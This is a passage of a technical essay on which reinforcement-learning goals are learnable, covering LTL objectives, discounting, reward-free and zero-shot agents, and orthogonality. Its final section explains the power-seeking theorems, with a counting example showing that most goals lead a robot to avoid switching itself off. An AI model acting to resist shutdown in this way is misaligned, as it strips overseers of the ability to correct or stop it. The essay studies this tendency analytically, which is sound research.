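The limit is allowed to depend on the precision and confidence demanded and on the numbers of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$, but not on the transition probabilities. The agent doesn't know those probabilities, so it couldn't use a limit that depended on them to decide when to stop.

### Two rooms that look alike

Linear temporal logic is a language for goals about whole courses of events. Computer scientists first used it to specify how systems should behave. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

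- "Eventually $a$" means that $a$ is true at some time, however late.
- "Always $a$" means that $a$ is true at every step.
- "Next $a$" means that $a$ is true one step from now, so "$a$ and next $a$" means that $a$ is true for two steps.

Combining the operators gives goals such as "eventually always upright", which means swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there. An infinite sequence of events either satisfies such a formula or doesn't, and the agent tries to maximize the probability of satisfying it.

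Two steps are enough to tell whether $a$ was true for two steps. But no finite history can rule out the "eventually" goal, which may still be achieved after $a$ has been false for a billion steps, or confirm the "always" goal, which may still fail after $a$ has been true for a billion steps. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that a temporal-logic goal is PAC-learnable if and only if some finite horizon always settles whether it has been achieved.

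The proof uses two worlds that are hard to tell apart. For example, a robot in a room with a red button and a blue button might want to reach the garden eventually. In the first world, each press of the red button opens the garden door with probability $p$, and each press of the blue button drops the robot into a cellar with probability $p$. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second world, the buttons' effects are swapped. Once the robot is in the garden or the cellar, it can't leave, except by starting again while it is still learning.

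1. In either world, the best policy is to keep pressing the right button. This is certain to work in the end, while pressing only the wrong button is certain to fail.
2. The two worlds look identical for as long as the buttons do nothing. The chance that $N$ presses reveal anything is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a million and $N$ is 10,000, that is about 1 per cent.
3. Any policy's chances of reaching the garden in the two worlds add up to 1, because whichever press finally has an effect is right in one world and wrong in the other. No policy is close to the best in both.
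4. A robot that has seen nothing can therefore do no better than guess, and in at least one of the worlds it will pick a good policy at most half the time. To be right with probability $1-\delta$ in both, it needs

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

5. For $\delta = 0.1$ and $p$ of one in a million, that is 1.6 million presses. But $p$ could be smaller still, so whatever $N$ someone fixes in advance, there is a pair of worlds for which it is too small.

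These worlds have only three states and two actions, and the argument holds even if the robot has unlimited computing power. It would still hold if the robot could sample any action in any state at will. The goal "never enter the cellar" is also unlearnable in the same two worlds.

The extension to other goals relies on a property of every goal without a deciding horizon. Some history could always loop forever with one verdict, but a different ending could reverse that verdict at any step. For example, a lamp that stays on forever satisfies "always on", but it could go out at any step. One can then build two worlds that keep the agent in the loop until a rare event occurs. One button leads to an ending that achieves the goal and the other to an ending that ruins it, and the agent doesn't know which is which.

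If the robot has a deadline, the problem disappears. Suppose it has to reach the garden within 1,000 presses. If $p$ is one in a million, even the right button succeeds only about 0.1 per cent of the time, so picking the wrong one barely lowers the robot's chance of success. An event too rare to show up in a reasonable number of samples is also too rare to matter much before the deadline. Without a deadline, though, an agent will eventually encounter that event, and its success may depend entirely on the outcome.

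Yang and colleagues also tested existing learning algorithms on this pair of worlds, with $p$ ranging from one in ten to one in a thousand. The smaller $p$ was, the more samples the algorithms needed to find a good policy reliably.

### Paperclips without a deadline

The same argument applies to goals that people wouldn't normally write in temporal logic. Suppose the garden contains a machine that makes paperclips forever, and the cellar contains nothing. A maximiser with the bounded score from earlier, $n/(n + 1{,}000{,}000)$ for $n$ paperclips, approaches a score of 1 if it finds the machine and stays at 0 if it doesn't. Its score doesn't depend on when the paperclips are made, so its goal isn't PAC-learnable. The goal of eventually curing a disease isn't PAC-learnable either if the cure is in the garden.

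Requiring tractable goals to be PAC-learnable is too strict, because the orthogonality thesis would then not cover the paperclip maximiser, its own standard example. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible world, but an actual agent lives in one world with one value of $p$. If that value is one in ten, the robot will learn what its buttons do within a few dozen presses, and someone whom Yudkowsky's aliens paid to reach the garden would learn no faster.

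So the theorem separates goals by whether they have a deadline, regardless of their content. One could make nearly any goal learnable by adding "within a thousand years".

### Goals whose score soon settles

Temporal logic only gives scores of 1 and 0. For objectives in general, Yang and colleagues found a condition that is enough for learnability, called uniform continuity. An objective $f$ meets it if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a horizon $H$ such that any two courses of events $w$ and $w'$ that agree for the first $H$ steps get nearly the same score:

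$$|f(w) - f(w')| \le \varepsilon.$$

Such an objective is learnable because the agent can ignore everything after step $H$. It picks an arbitrary continuation for each possible history of $H$ steps and scores the history as if events would continue that way, which introduces an error of at most $\varepsilon$. This leaves a problem with a fixed number of steps, for which PAC reinforcement learning algorithms already existed. The score may depend on the whole history, so the agent has to treat each history as a separate state. The number of histories grows exponentially with $H$, so the experience required for the guarantee can be finite and still far more than any real agent could gather.

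When computation counts as well as samples, the corresponding condition is that the objective is computable, meaning that a program can read the course of events and print better and better approximations to its score. The program prints each approximation after reading only finitely many steps. Since there are finitely many states and actions, for any given accuracy a single horizon $H$ is enough for all courses of events, and a program can find that $H$. Every computable objective is therefore uniformly continuous, and an agent can learn it with an algorithm.

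Neither condition is necessary. Consider a goal that scores 0 for the sequence $abaabaaab\ldots$, in which each run of $a$s is one longer than the last, and 1 for everything else. It isn't continuous, because two sequences can agree for any finite number of steps and still score 0 and 1. But in a finite world, an agent whose actions depend only on the current state has no chance of producing exactly this sequence, because counting the longer and longer runs would take ever more memory. Any such agent therefore scores 1 without learning anything. Yang and colleagues knew of no similar objective in the literature and conjectured that their condition covers most or all of the objectives known to be learnable.

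Continuity also ensures that a best policy exists for AIXI-like agents. Both difficulties come from goals that give great weight to the distant future.

### The price of patience

The most common way to make a goal continuous is to discount later rewards by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. A constant reward of 1 per step is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. This total is also roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks.

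How patient an agent is belongs to its goal, since two agents that both want paperclips but discount them differently will rank some policies differently. Patience also has a known price in samples. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, an agent that can sample any action in any state needs about

$$N \approx \frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2}$$

samples to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, arrived at this formula for the closely related task of estimating how good each action is. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a lower limit for finding policies too: with noticeably fewer samples, no algorithm is reliable in every world. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, discovered gaps in Azar and colleagues'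 2013 proof of the lower limit. They supplied a new proof for agents that decide in advance how often to sample each action, and an algorithm that matches it up to a constant. The samples only record how the world behaves, so an agent could reuse them for other rewards.

For the robot workshop with 1,000 states and ten actions, the formula gives about ten million samples for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 multiplies this by 1,000, to ten billion.

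Much of that increase comes from holding $\varepsilon$ fixed while the scale of the values changes. An error of 1 is a tenth of the range when values run from 0 to 10, but only a hundredth when they run to 100. If the agent accepts an error of a fixed share $\eta$ of the range, then $\varepsilon = \eta/(1-\gamma)$, and the formula becomes

$$N \approx \frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta^2}.$$

The more patient agent now needs only ten times as many samples. The relative measure is usually fairer for comparing goals, because doubling every reward doubles every absolute error but leaves the goal unchanged. The absolute measure makes sense if the units matter, for example if somebody cares about each lost paperclip.

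Even the factor of ten is a worst case. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023) considers worlds in which the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. Here $H$ now stands for the bias span, which is roughly the largest long-run advantage of starting in one state rather than another. Once $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at least $H$, the number of samples needed is only about $|S||A|H/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$. With relative error, the discount factor cancels out.

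| Samples needed at $\gamma = 0.99$ compared with $\gamma = 0.9$ | Fixed absolute error | Error as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over all worlds | 1,000 times as many | 10 times as many |
| Worlds with a bias span of at most 10 | 100 times as many | The same number |

Patience therefore makes a goal harder to learn mainly when mistakes have lasting effects. If the agent can recover from them quickly, it can learn what it needs from short-run experience.

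An agent could also maximise its average reward per step over an endless future, without discounting. Zurek and Chen also settled how much experience this takes. The amount grows in proportion to the bias span or, in a slightly weaker result, to the world's diameter, which is the expected number of steps between the two states hardest to travel between. Both quantities depend on the unknown probabilities. If the garden and the cellar had doors back to the room, the diameter of the robot's world would be at least $1/p$, or a million steps, and the robot would have no way of knowing this at the start.

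### Learning in any computable world

Learning is easier in finite worlds where the robot can start again. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) studied agents that have a single life in an environment that could be any deterministic computer program. They set no limit on the number of samples and asked only whether the agent eventually does as well as possible from the situation it has reached. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero in every such environment, and weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over time does.

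No agent achieves the strong version under any computable discounting. Suppose that "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" always pays 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop playing long runs of "down". If $\gamma = 0.99$, there is a time after which it never plays "down" 29 times in a row. In a second environment that looks the same to this agent, 29 successive "downs" unlock a reward of 1 for every "down" that follows. Playing "down" continuously would be worth about 0.75 there, on a scale where a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, but the agent gets 0.5 forever.

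The weak version lets an agent keep experimenting, as long as the fraction of its time spent on experiments tends to zero. Whether this is possible depends on how the agent discounts future rewards. With a constant discount factor, a weakly optimal agent exists, but no program can compute its policy, because for any computable agent there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the agent is about to take. Legg's theorem about predictors uses the same idea.

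If the reward at step $k$ instead has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, even an uncomputable agent can't be weakly optimal. Under this discounting, half of what the agent still cares about at step $t$ lies beyond step $2t$, so it looks further ahead as it ages. Lattimore and Hutter think agents should be allowed to do this, and note that people also tend to become less short-sighted with age. But to find out whether a long run of "down" is worthwhile, the agent has to keep it up for a time proportional to its age. Repeated experiments take up a substantial share of its life, but if it stops experimenting, it may miss a worthwhile run.

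Later results are more encouraging. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) shows that agents can be asymptotically optimal in a finite class of environments, or in certain well-behaved infinite classes. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent whose probability of exploring falls towards zero. If the agent looks only a limited distance ahead, its shortfall from optimal performance vanishes with probability 1. The 2011 argument doesn't apply to this agent, because that argument requires a run of "downs" that the agent is certain never to try.

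Asymptotic optimality is a modest standard, however, and even the robot in the cellar meets it. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent is asymptotically optimal after it enters a "hell" state it can't escape, because every policy is equally good from then on.

### What a little knowledge of the world buys

The negative theorem about temporal logic depends on $p$ being completely unknown. If someone tells the robot that $p$ is at least one in a million, it can plan on 4.6 million presses and have a 99 per cent chance of learning what its buttons do. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, attribute the negative result mainly to the unknown minimum probability. Given a lower bound on that probability, their algorithm first learns which transitions are possible and then how likely they are. Over $K$ attempts, its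 average shortfall from the best policy shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{K}$, up to a constant that depends on the world.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, get a PAC guarantee by using different information, the recurrence time $T$, which is roughly how long one has to watch a policy to tell what it will do forever. The number of samples is polynomial in $T$ and the other quantities. In one of their tests, an agent had to keep visiting two squares of a small grid without falling into a trap. The recurrence time was 19 steps, the program ran for about 40 minutes, and every learned policy they observed was optimal.

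An agent that only knows the minimum probability $p_{\min}$ can work out a limit on $T$:

$$T \le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\left(1 - p_{\min}^{|S|}\right)}.$$

This limit can be very large. With ten states, a minimum probability of one in ten and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is about 600 billion steps. The extra knowledge makes a guarantee possible, but the guarantee may still be useless. Most worlds probably require far fewer steps than the formula gives.

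The agent can't learn this lower bound from its own experience, because something that hasn't happened in $N$ tries may have a probability of zero or one well below $1/N$. The bound has to come from elsewhere, such as physics, a manufacturer's tests or a designer's assumptions. People rely on such sources all the time, which may be why goals without deadlines don't seem unlearnable.

An agent with no such knowledge can still learn in the limit. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved this for all omega-regular goals, a class that includes every goal in temporal logic. These are the goals that a machine with a finite memory can check as an infinite course of events unfolds. Their method has two stages:

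- They translate the goal into an average reward. This takes some memory. For a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, a reward for single steps won't do, because one visit makes no difference to an average over an endless drive. A small "reward machine" that counts visits can pay 1 per step for as long as the count is exactly one.
- The agent then solves a series of discounted problems. In round $k$ it uses a discount factor of $1 - 1/k$, with ever smaller margins for error. With probability 1, it makes only finitely many mistakes, and from some round onwards it has an optimal policy whenever it hasn't made one.

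But the agent cannot tell when it has reached that round, so it can never stop and declare that it has a good policy. The method also needs a simulator, because a robot that practised in the real room might end up in the cellar long before its policy was good.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for restarts by restricting both the goal and the world. The goal must be one that no finite run of mistakes can spoil, such as visiting two places again and again forever. The world must let the agent get from any state to any other, or nearly so. Under these conditions, agents converge on optimal policies over a single uninterrupted life, though again with no known bound on how long this takes. For goals that require something to keep happening, subject to a constraint, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement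 Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives near-optimal sample counts when the agent has a simulator, but leaves omega-regular goals in general to future work.

The first restriction creates a difference between kinds of goals. An agent that wants something to happen eventually can fail repeatedly and still succeed, provided that no failure is final, but an agent that wants something never to happen can't learn by making the mistake, because one mistake makes its goal impossible to achieve. Many moral rules are prohibitions of this kind, and an agent that took "never cause a death" as an absolute goal would have to learn almost everything about it from simulators or other people's experience. The same is true of an agent that wants never to run out of paperclips. But a moral agent that wants as few deaths as possible can learn from a mistake, however terrible.

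### A learnable goal that is nearly the same

In practice, people usually change the goal slightly. In a variant of temporal logic called geometric LTL, each "eventually" and "always" expires with some fixed probability at every step, so "eventually" means "before this operator expires". Yang and colleagues proved that these goals are PAC-learnable, along with others that get closer to ordinary temporal logic as their discount factors approach 1.

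The discounted goal can call for different behaviour from the original. Suppose a robot can reach a garden by a shortcut, which takes one step and works with probability 0.9 but otherwise destroys the robot, or by a path that always works and takes 20 steps. If its goal is to reach the garden eventually, it should take the path. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the path is worth $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82, and the shortcut is worth $0.9 \times 0.99$, or about 0.89, so it should take the shortcut. With a discount factor of 0.999, it should take the path again. In a finite world, a high enough discount factor makes the two goals agree, but how high it must be depends on the same unknown probabilities that made the original goal unlearnable. Kazemi and colleagues add that many learning algorithms become unstable as the discount factor approaches 1.

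In the room with two buttons, the discounted goal is easy to learn because the choice of button barely matters. If the robot discounts by 0.99 per step and $p$ is one in a million, pressing the right button is worth only about 0.0001, because the door will probably open so late that discounting leaves the reward with almost no value. Both buttons are within 0.01 of the best policy, so the robot can meet the PAC standard without ever finding out which one leads to the garden.

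## Agents built for one goal and agents that can take on any goal

If red is the right button for reaching the garden, a robot that has learned what both buttons do is no better at getting there than one that training has only given a habit of pressing red. But the first robot could easily switch goals. If its owner asked it to go to the cellar instead, it would press the other button, while the second robot would keep pressing red whatever its owner asked.

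The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that someone could build an agent for any given goal, from orthogonality at run time, which means that a single agent can switch between arbitrary goals while operating. The red-pressing robot is compatible with orthogonality in design, because its owner could have trained a blue-pressing robot just as easily, but it has no orthogonality at run time.

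### What it costs to keep the goal separate

An agent that can switch goals has three separate parts. A world-model predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function ranks those consequences, and a planner looks for the actions that lead to the best ones. Replacing the reward function doesn't require changing the other two parts. According to the essay, this flexibility takes a lot of computation because the agent has to plan at every step. Most trained agents avoid that computation by storing the results of planning in a policy, which is quick to use but only suits the reward it was trained on. Some also learn only the facts about the world that affect their reward.

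In the robot workshop, planning for 1,000 states, ten actions and 100 steps took about a billion operations. This produced a table of 100,000 entries, one for each state and step, so the agent needs only one look-up per step. If the owner now wants a full battery instead of paperclips, the table is useless and the agent must do another billion operations. In a world this small, though, the agent has to plan again only when its goal changes. The essay's trade-off matters more in a world of 300 yes-or-no facts, where no table could cover every state.

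Readers of the essay objected that the orthogonality thesis is only about which agents can be designed. This is correct, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky require only that each goal has some suitable agent. One reader added that the thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely or takes little computation. The essay's author accepted that "orthogonality" was a confusing name for the run-time property and suggested "well-factoredness". Specialisation may even support the strong form of the thesis, because a policy trained for one goal usually takes less computation to run than a planner that can pursue any goal.

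The essay exposes a gap in the earlier argument that a goal adds little more than its own length to an agent. The agent in that argument combines a utility function with a planner that accepts any utility function, so it has run-time orthogonality. The argument shows that a short agent exists for every goal, but that agent may be slow.

### Exploring before the goal is known

The essay calls full generality "prohibitively expensive" but gives no figures. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much extra experience it takes. Their agent explores an unknown world in episodes of $H$ steps without seeing any reward. Someone then gives it a reward function, which pays between 0 and 1 per step, and it must find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best without collecting more data. It does this as follows:

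1. For each state and each step of the episode, the agent makes up a reward that pays 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It trains on this reward with an ordinary learning algorithm, which gives it policies that reach the state about as often as possible.
2. It repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, follows it for an episode and records what happens. States that are almost impossible to reach get few visits, but they hardly matter to any goal.
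3. It estimates the transition probabilities from its records.
4. When a reward function arrives, it plans in the estimated world, for example by dynamic programming.

The records serve for any number of reward functions, even ones that an adversary chooses after seeing them. Jin and colleagues proved that this guarantee requires more experience than learning a single known reward, by a factor of the number of states. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, settled how the requirement depends on $H$ when the transition probabilities may change from step to step. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of episodes needed are

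$$N_{\text{any}} \approx \frac{H^3 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{one}} \approx \frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. In a world with 100 states, ten actions and ten steps per episode, an agent with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ needs about 25 million episodes for one known reward and 2.5 billion for any reward, or 100 times as many.

A simple example explains the factor of 100. A lever releases a ball in one of 100 colours, all about equally likely. If the agent knows in advance what each colour is worth, it only has to estimate the average value of a pull, and its errors about individual colours mostly cancel out. But if someone sets the values afterwards and gives high values to exactly the colours that happened to come up too often in the agent's records, the errors add up, and the total is roughly ten times as large. Errors shrink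 with the square root of the number of pulls, so the agent needs roughly 100 times as many pulls to be equally accurate.

Most goals are not chosen to exploit gaps in an agent's records. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) considers an agent that has to prepare for $N$ goals that don't depend on what it saw. The experience required grows only with the logarithm of $N$. In a world of 100 states, preparing for a million goals instead of one less than doubles the number of episodes in the paper's guarantee. The logarithm also helps explain the factor of $S$. There are $2^{100}$ ways to sort 100 states into good and bad, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 69, not far from the number of states.

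*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) showed that, for a moderate number of goals, the main term in the best guarantees is the same as for a single goal. But the guarantee also has a second term, which is negligible only if the agent needs great accuracy. In the example world, $\varepsilon$ must be below about one in a trillion. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm raises this threshold to one in a thousand.

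The need for extra experience can also disappear if the world has a simple structure. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, studied worlds in which the transition probabilities and rewards are weighted sums of $d$ known features. The experience required grows with $d^2$ whether or not the agent knows its reward in advance, because in the worst case even an agent with one goal has to explore everything. This result covers only rewards that are weighted sums of those features.

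In all these results, the agent's task is harder because it does not know its goal in advance. An agent built to make paperclips and one built to cure diseases both avoid this added difficulty, so it gives no reason to expect one goal over the other. The results also assume episodes of fixed length, so they do not apply to goals that no fixed amount of experience is enough to learn.

### What a general agent has to know

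An agent might seem able to avoid learning how its world works by training directly on many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this is impossible if the goals involve enough steps. They considered agents that can pursue any goal made up of at most $n$ sub-goals, with a chance of success at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. From the choices of such an agent, one can work out each transition probability $P$ of its world with an error of at most

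$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to offer the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two ways. For example, a robot could announce "few" and succeed if at most $k$ of its next $n$ button presses open a door, or announce "many" and succeed if more than $k$ do. A competent robot picks the more likely option. The value of $k$ at which it switches from "many" to "few", divided by $n$, is roughly the probability that a press opens the door. For a perfect agent and an event with a probability of one half, the error in this estimate is at most 0.1 when $n$ is 51 and 0.01 when $n$ is 5,001.

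Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world and does not act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that don't meet these conditions.

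Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that cares only about the next step. It chooses perfectly, but the transition probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. This supports the essay's claim that a specialised agent can do without knowledge that a general one needs. However, their proof that general agents need a world-model uses only about $n$ simple goals, so an agent doesn't have to be very general to need one. An agent with a world-model has the information to plan for any other well-defined goal, although the planning may be hard.

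### Storing the answers in advance

Jin and colleagues' agent still has to plan each time it gets a new reward. Zero-shot reinforcement learning tries to remove this step too. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-shot agent as one that must produce a good policy for a new reward without further training, planning or substantial computation.

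One method uses successor features. The designer chooses some features $\phi$ of each step, such as the number of paperclips made and the battery charge used. For each of several policies, the agent learns the total of each feature that it can expect from then on, with later steps discounted:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\phi_0 + \gamma\phi_1 + \gamma^2\phi_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where $\phi_0$ lists the features of the first step, in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$ and so on list those of the steps that follow under policy $\pi$. If a new reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $w$, the value of the policy is $\psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w$. Suppose that a hasty policy makes ten paperclips and uses eight units of charge, while a careful one makes six and uses two. For an owner who cares only about paperclips, the hasty policy wins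 by ten to six. If each unit of charge costs as much as a paperclip is worth, the careful policy wins by four to two. The agent can compare its policies without learning anything new, but it can't serve an owner who cares about noise unless some feature records noise.

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, avoid hand-picked features. Their agent learns two functions, $F$ and $B$, which turn situations into lists of $d$ numbers. $B(s',a')$ describes a state and action that the agent might reach, and $F(s,a,z)$ describes the future that follows from its present state and action under a policy labelled $z$. The agent trains them so that the product $F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s',a')$ shows how much discounted time it will spend at $(s',a')$, relative to how often that pair appears in its training data. Given a new reward $r$, it does the following:

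1. It multiplies $B(s,a)$ by $r(s,a)$ for each state and action in its data and takes the average. The resulting list of $d$ numbers, $z_r$, is its summary of the goal.
2. In each state $s$, it takes the action with the largest value of $F(s,a,z_r) \cdot z_r$.

If training was perfect, that product equals the expected reward from taking action $a$ and then following the policy labelled $z_r$. The policy always picks the action that maximizes this expected reward. Changing a single choice therefore cannot improve the policy, and in a Markov decision process this makes it optimal.

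An agent can be trained perfectly for every reward only if $d$ is at least the number of state-action pairs, which is 10,000 for the robot workshop. With $d = 100$, the agent summarises 10,000 independent reward values in 100 numbers. At least 9,900 independent directions in the space of rewards have a summary of zero, so the agent treats those rewards as zero, and adding one of them to another goal doesn't change its behaviour. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that when $d$ is too small, the agent's estimates of value are arbitrarily far off for some rewards.

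In practice, the loss depends on which rewards the agent ignores. Touati and Ollivier expected a small $d$ to preserve rewards that vary smoothly over long distances and to blur local details. In a maze with $d = 25$, their agent often stopped right next to its goal. With $d$ around 100, it could navigate a version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man from the screen image alone. An agent like this can take on a wide range of goals, but it does worse at those that depend on fine distinctions. A designer who knows that a particular distinction will matter can train $B$ to represent it.

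### How well zero-shot agents perform

In small worlds, an agent that switches goals instantly can perform almost as well as the best possible policy. *SUAF* (2026) compares several methods in finite worlds where the best policy can be computed exactly. It scores them on a scale where 0 is the policy that collected the data and 1 is the best possible. On tasks it classes as in-distribution, a method called TD-JEPA scored 0.993, forward-backward representations scored 0.929, and the weakest method scored 0.006.

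Results are more mixed in simulated robotics. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on a four-legged robot that had to reach places in a maze. One of them, forward-backward representations, succeeded 77.5 per cent of the time in a medium maze and 52.4 per cent in a large one. With a different set of training data for the medium maze, it succeeded 50.3 per cent of the time, while three of the other methods stayed below 4 per cent.

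Tu and colleagues traced some of the failures to the way agents summarise a new reward. The usual method picks the summary that best fits the reward on average over all states. If only a few states have a high reward, the fit mostly reflects the others and may give the target a low value. They adjusted the summary to keep high-reward states above low-reward ones, without retraining the agent. This raised the success rates of forward-backward representations to 88.8 per cent in the medium maze and 63.5 per cent in the large one. Evidently, the agents had already learned better policies than the ones the usual method selected.

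These figures also depend on how researchers implement each method. Zheng and colleagues' version of forward-backward learning scored only 25 on the large maze. They found that the method failed to converge even in a world with three states, apparently because $F$ and the policies depend on each other and keep changing together. Their simpler variant, which learns from one fixed policy and improves on it once, did converge and performed 24 per cent better on average over ten sets of tasks. But it scored 0.599 in *SUAF*'s finite worlds, well below the original method.

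Zero-shot agents can now control humanoid robots, but the goals they accept are mostly about movement. *OMG* (2026) describes two systems based on forward-backward representations, Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero, that can imitate motions and reach target poses on request. It notes that such systems work close to the level of individual movements. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) found that standard methods perform worse when the agent sees only part of the state, and that giving the agent a memory helps.

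### Goals given in a prompt

Agents based on language models accept a much wider range of goals. The same model can fix a program, plan a journey or draft a contract, depending on the prompt, without retraining. This looks like strong evidence of run-time orthogonality. It also makes these agents retargetable, meaning that changing one input can direct them toward a different outcome.

A reader commenting on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggested a limit to this range, which is that such models are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given their training data, or roughly any goal a human might have. The commenter expected this to be most true before developers train a model further on the outcomes of its actions, and guessed that some of the flexibility would remain afterward. Another reader expected that which goals are easy would depend on the training, so that an agent trained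 to play games would take more readily to seeking power than to friendly conversation, while the reverse would be true of a chat agent. Neither commenter gave measurements to support these expectations.

Zhang and colleagues' logarithm suggests why such a range might be feasible. At most $2^{1000}$ goals can be stated in exactly 1,000 bits, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 693. In a world of 300 yes-or-no facts, preparing for every possible reward would involve a factor of $2^{300}$. An agent that only has to handle goals people can write down therefore faces a far smaller penalty for generality. This is only an analogy, because the theorem applies to worlds small enough for an agent to visit every state that matters, and language models don't learn that way.

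A prompted goal may also not be terminal. The model may have one lasting disposition, to do what users ask, and pursue each request as a means to that. It would then resemble the person who makes paperclips for Yudkowsky's aliens. He argues that paperclips are equally hard to make whether they are a means or an end, so the model's success is good evidence that one agent can plan for many different goals, but weaker evidence that an agent can easily change what it values for its own sake. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, but a refusal doesn't show that the model couldn't plan for the goal.

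To test how wide a range of goals an agent can take on, one could give it pairs of goals that are equally hard to plan for, one ordinary and one that no human would have. For example, it could arrange a warehouse with the most popular goods nearest the door, and then with the goods whose names contain the most vowels nearest the door. If it did much worse on the strange goal, that would suggest its flexibility is limited to familiar goals. If a little training on the strange goal closed the gap, the limit would apply only at run time, and orthogonality in design would be unaffected.

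## What the power-seeking theorems assume about goals

An agent may behave in much the same way under most of the goals it could have. For example, someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to make paperclips both have a reason to stay alive. Writers on AI risk call this idea instrumental convergence. They often combine it with the orthogonality thesis to argue that even if a machine's final goal could be almost anything, some of its instrumental goals would be predictable. Several researchers have turned instrumental convergence into theorems by counting goals. Their results depend on which goals they treat as equally likely, and therefore on whether simple or easily achieved goals should get more weight.

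### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In a finite Markov decision process, they measure the power of an agent in state $s$ by averaging over reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the value of the best policy from $s$ when the reward function is $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

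Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can settle in whichever of two rooms has the higher reward has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

These figures depend on how the rewards are drawn. If the only reward were for being off, the off state would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for statements that are true of most goals, whatever collection of goals they start from. They do this by taking a goal and rearranging which outcomes get which scores.

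The smallest interesting case has four outcomes. A robot can either switch itself off or enter a hall that leads to a workshop, a garden and a cellar. It stays forever wherever it ends up, and it cares only about the long run.

1. Take any goal under which off is the best outcome. For example, off might score 10, the workshop 6, the garden 3 and the cellar 1.
2. Swap the scores of off and the workshop. The result is a goal under which the workshop is best. Swapping off with the garden or the cellar gives two more goals that favour staying on.
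3. No two goals that favour off produce the same goal in this way. The place with the highest score shows which swap produced a goal, and one can undo that swap to recover the original.
4. Goals that favour staying on therefore outnumber goals that favour off by three to one. Of the 24 ways to assign four different scores to the four outcomes, 18 give the highest score to a room and 6 give it to off, so 75 per cent of these goals avoid off.

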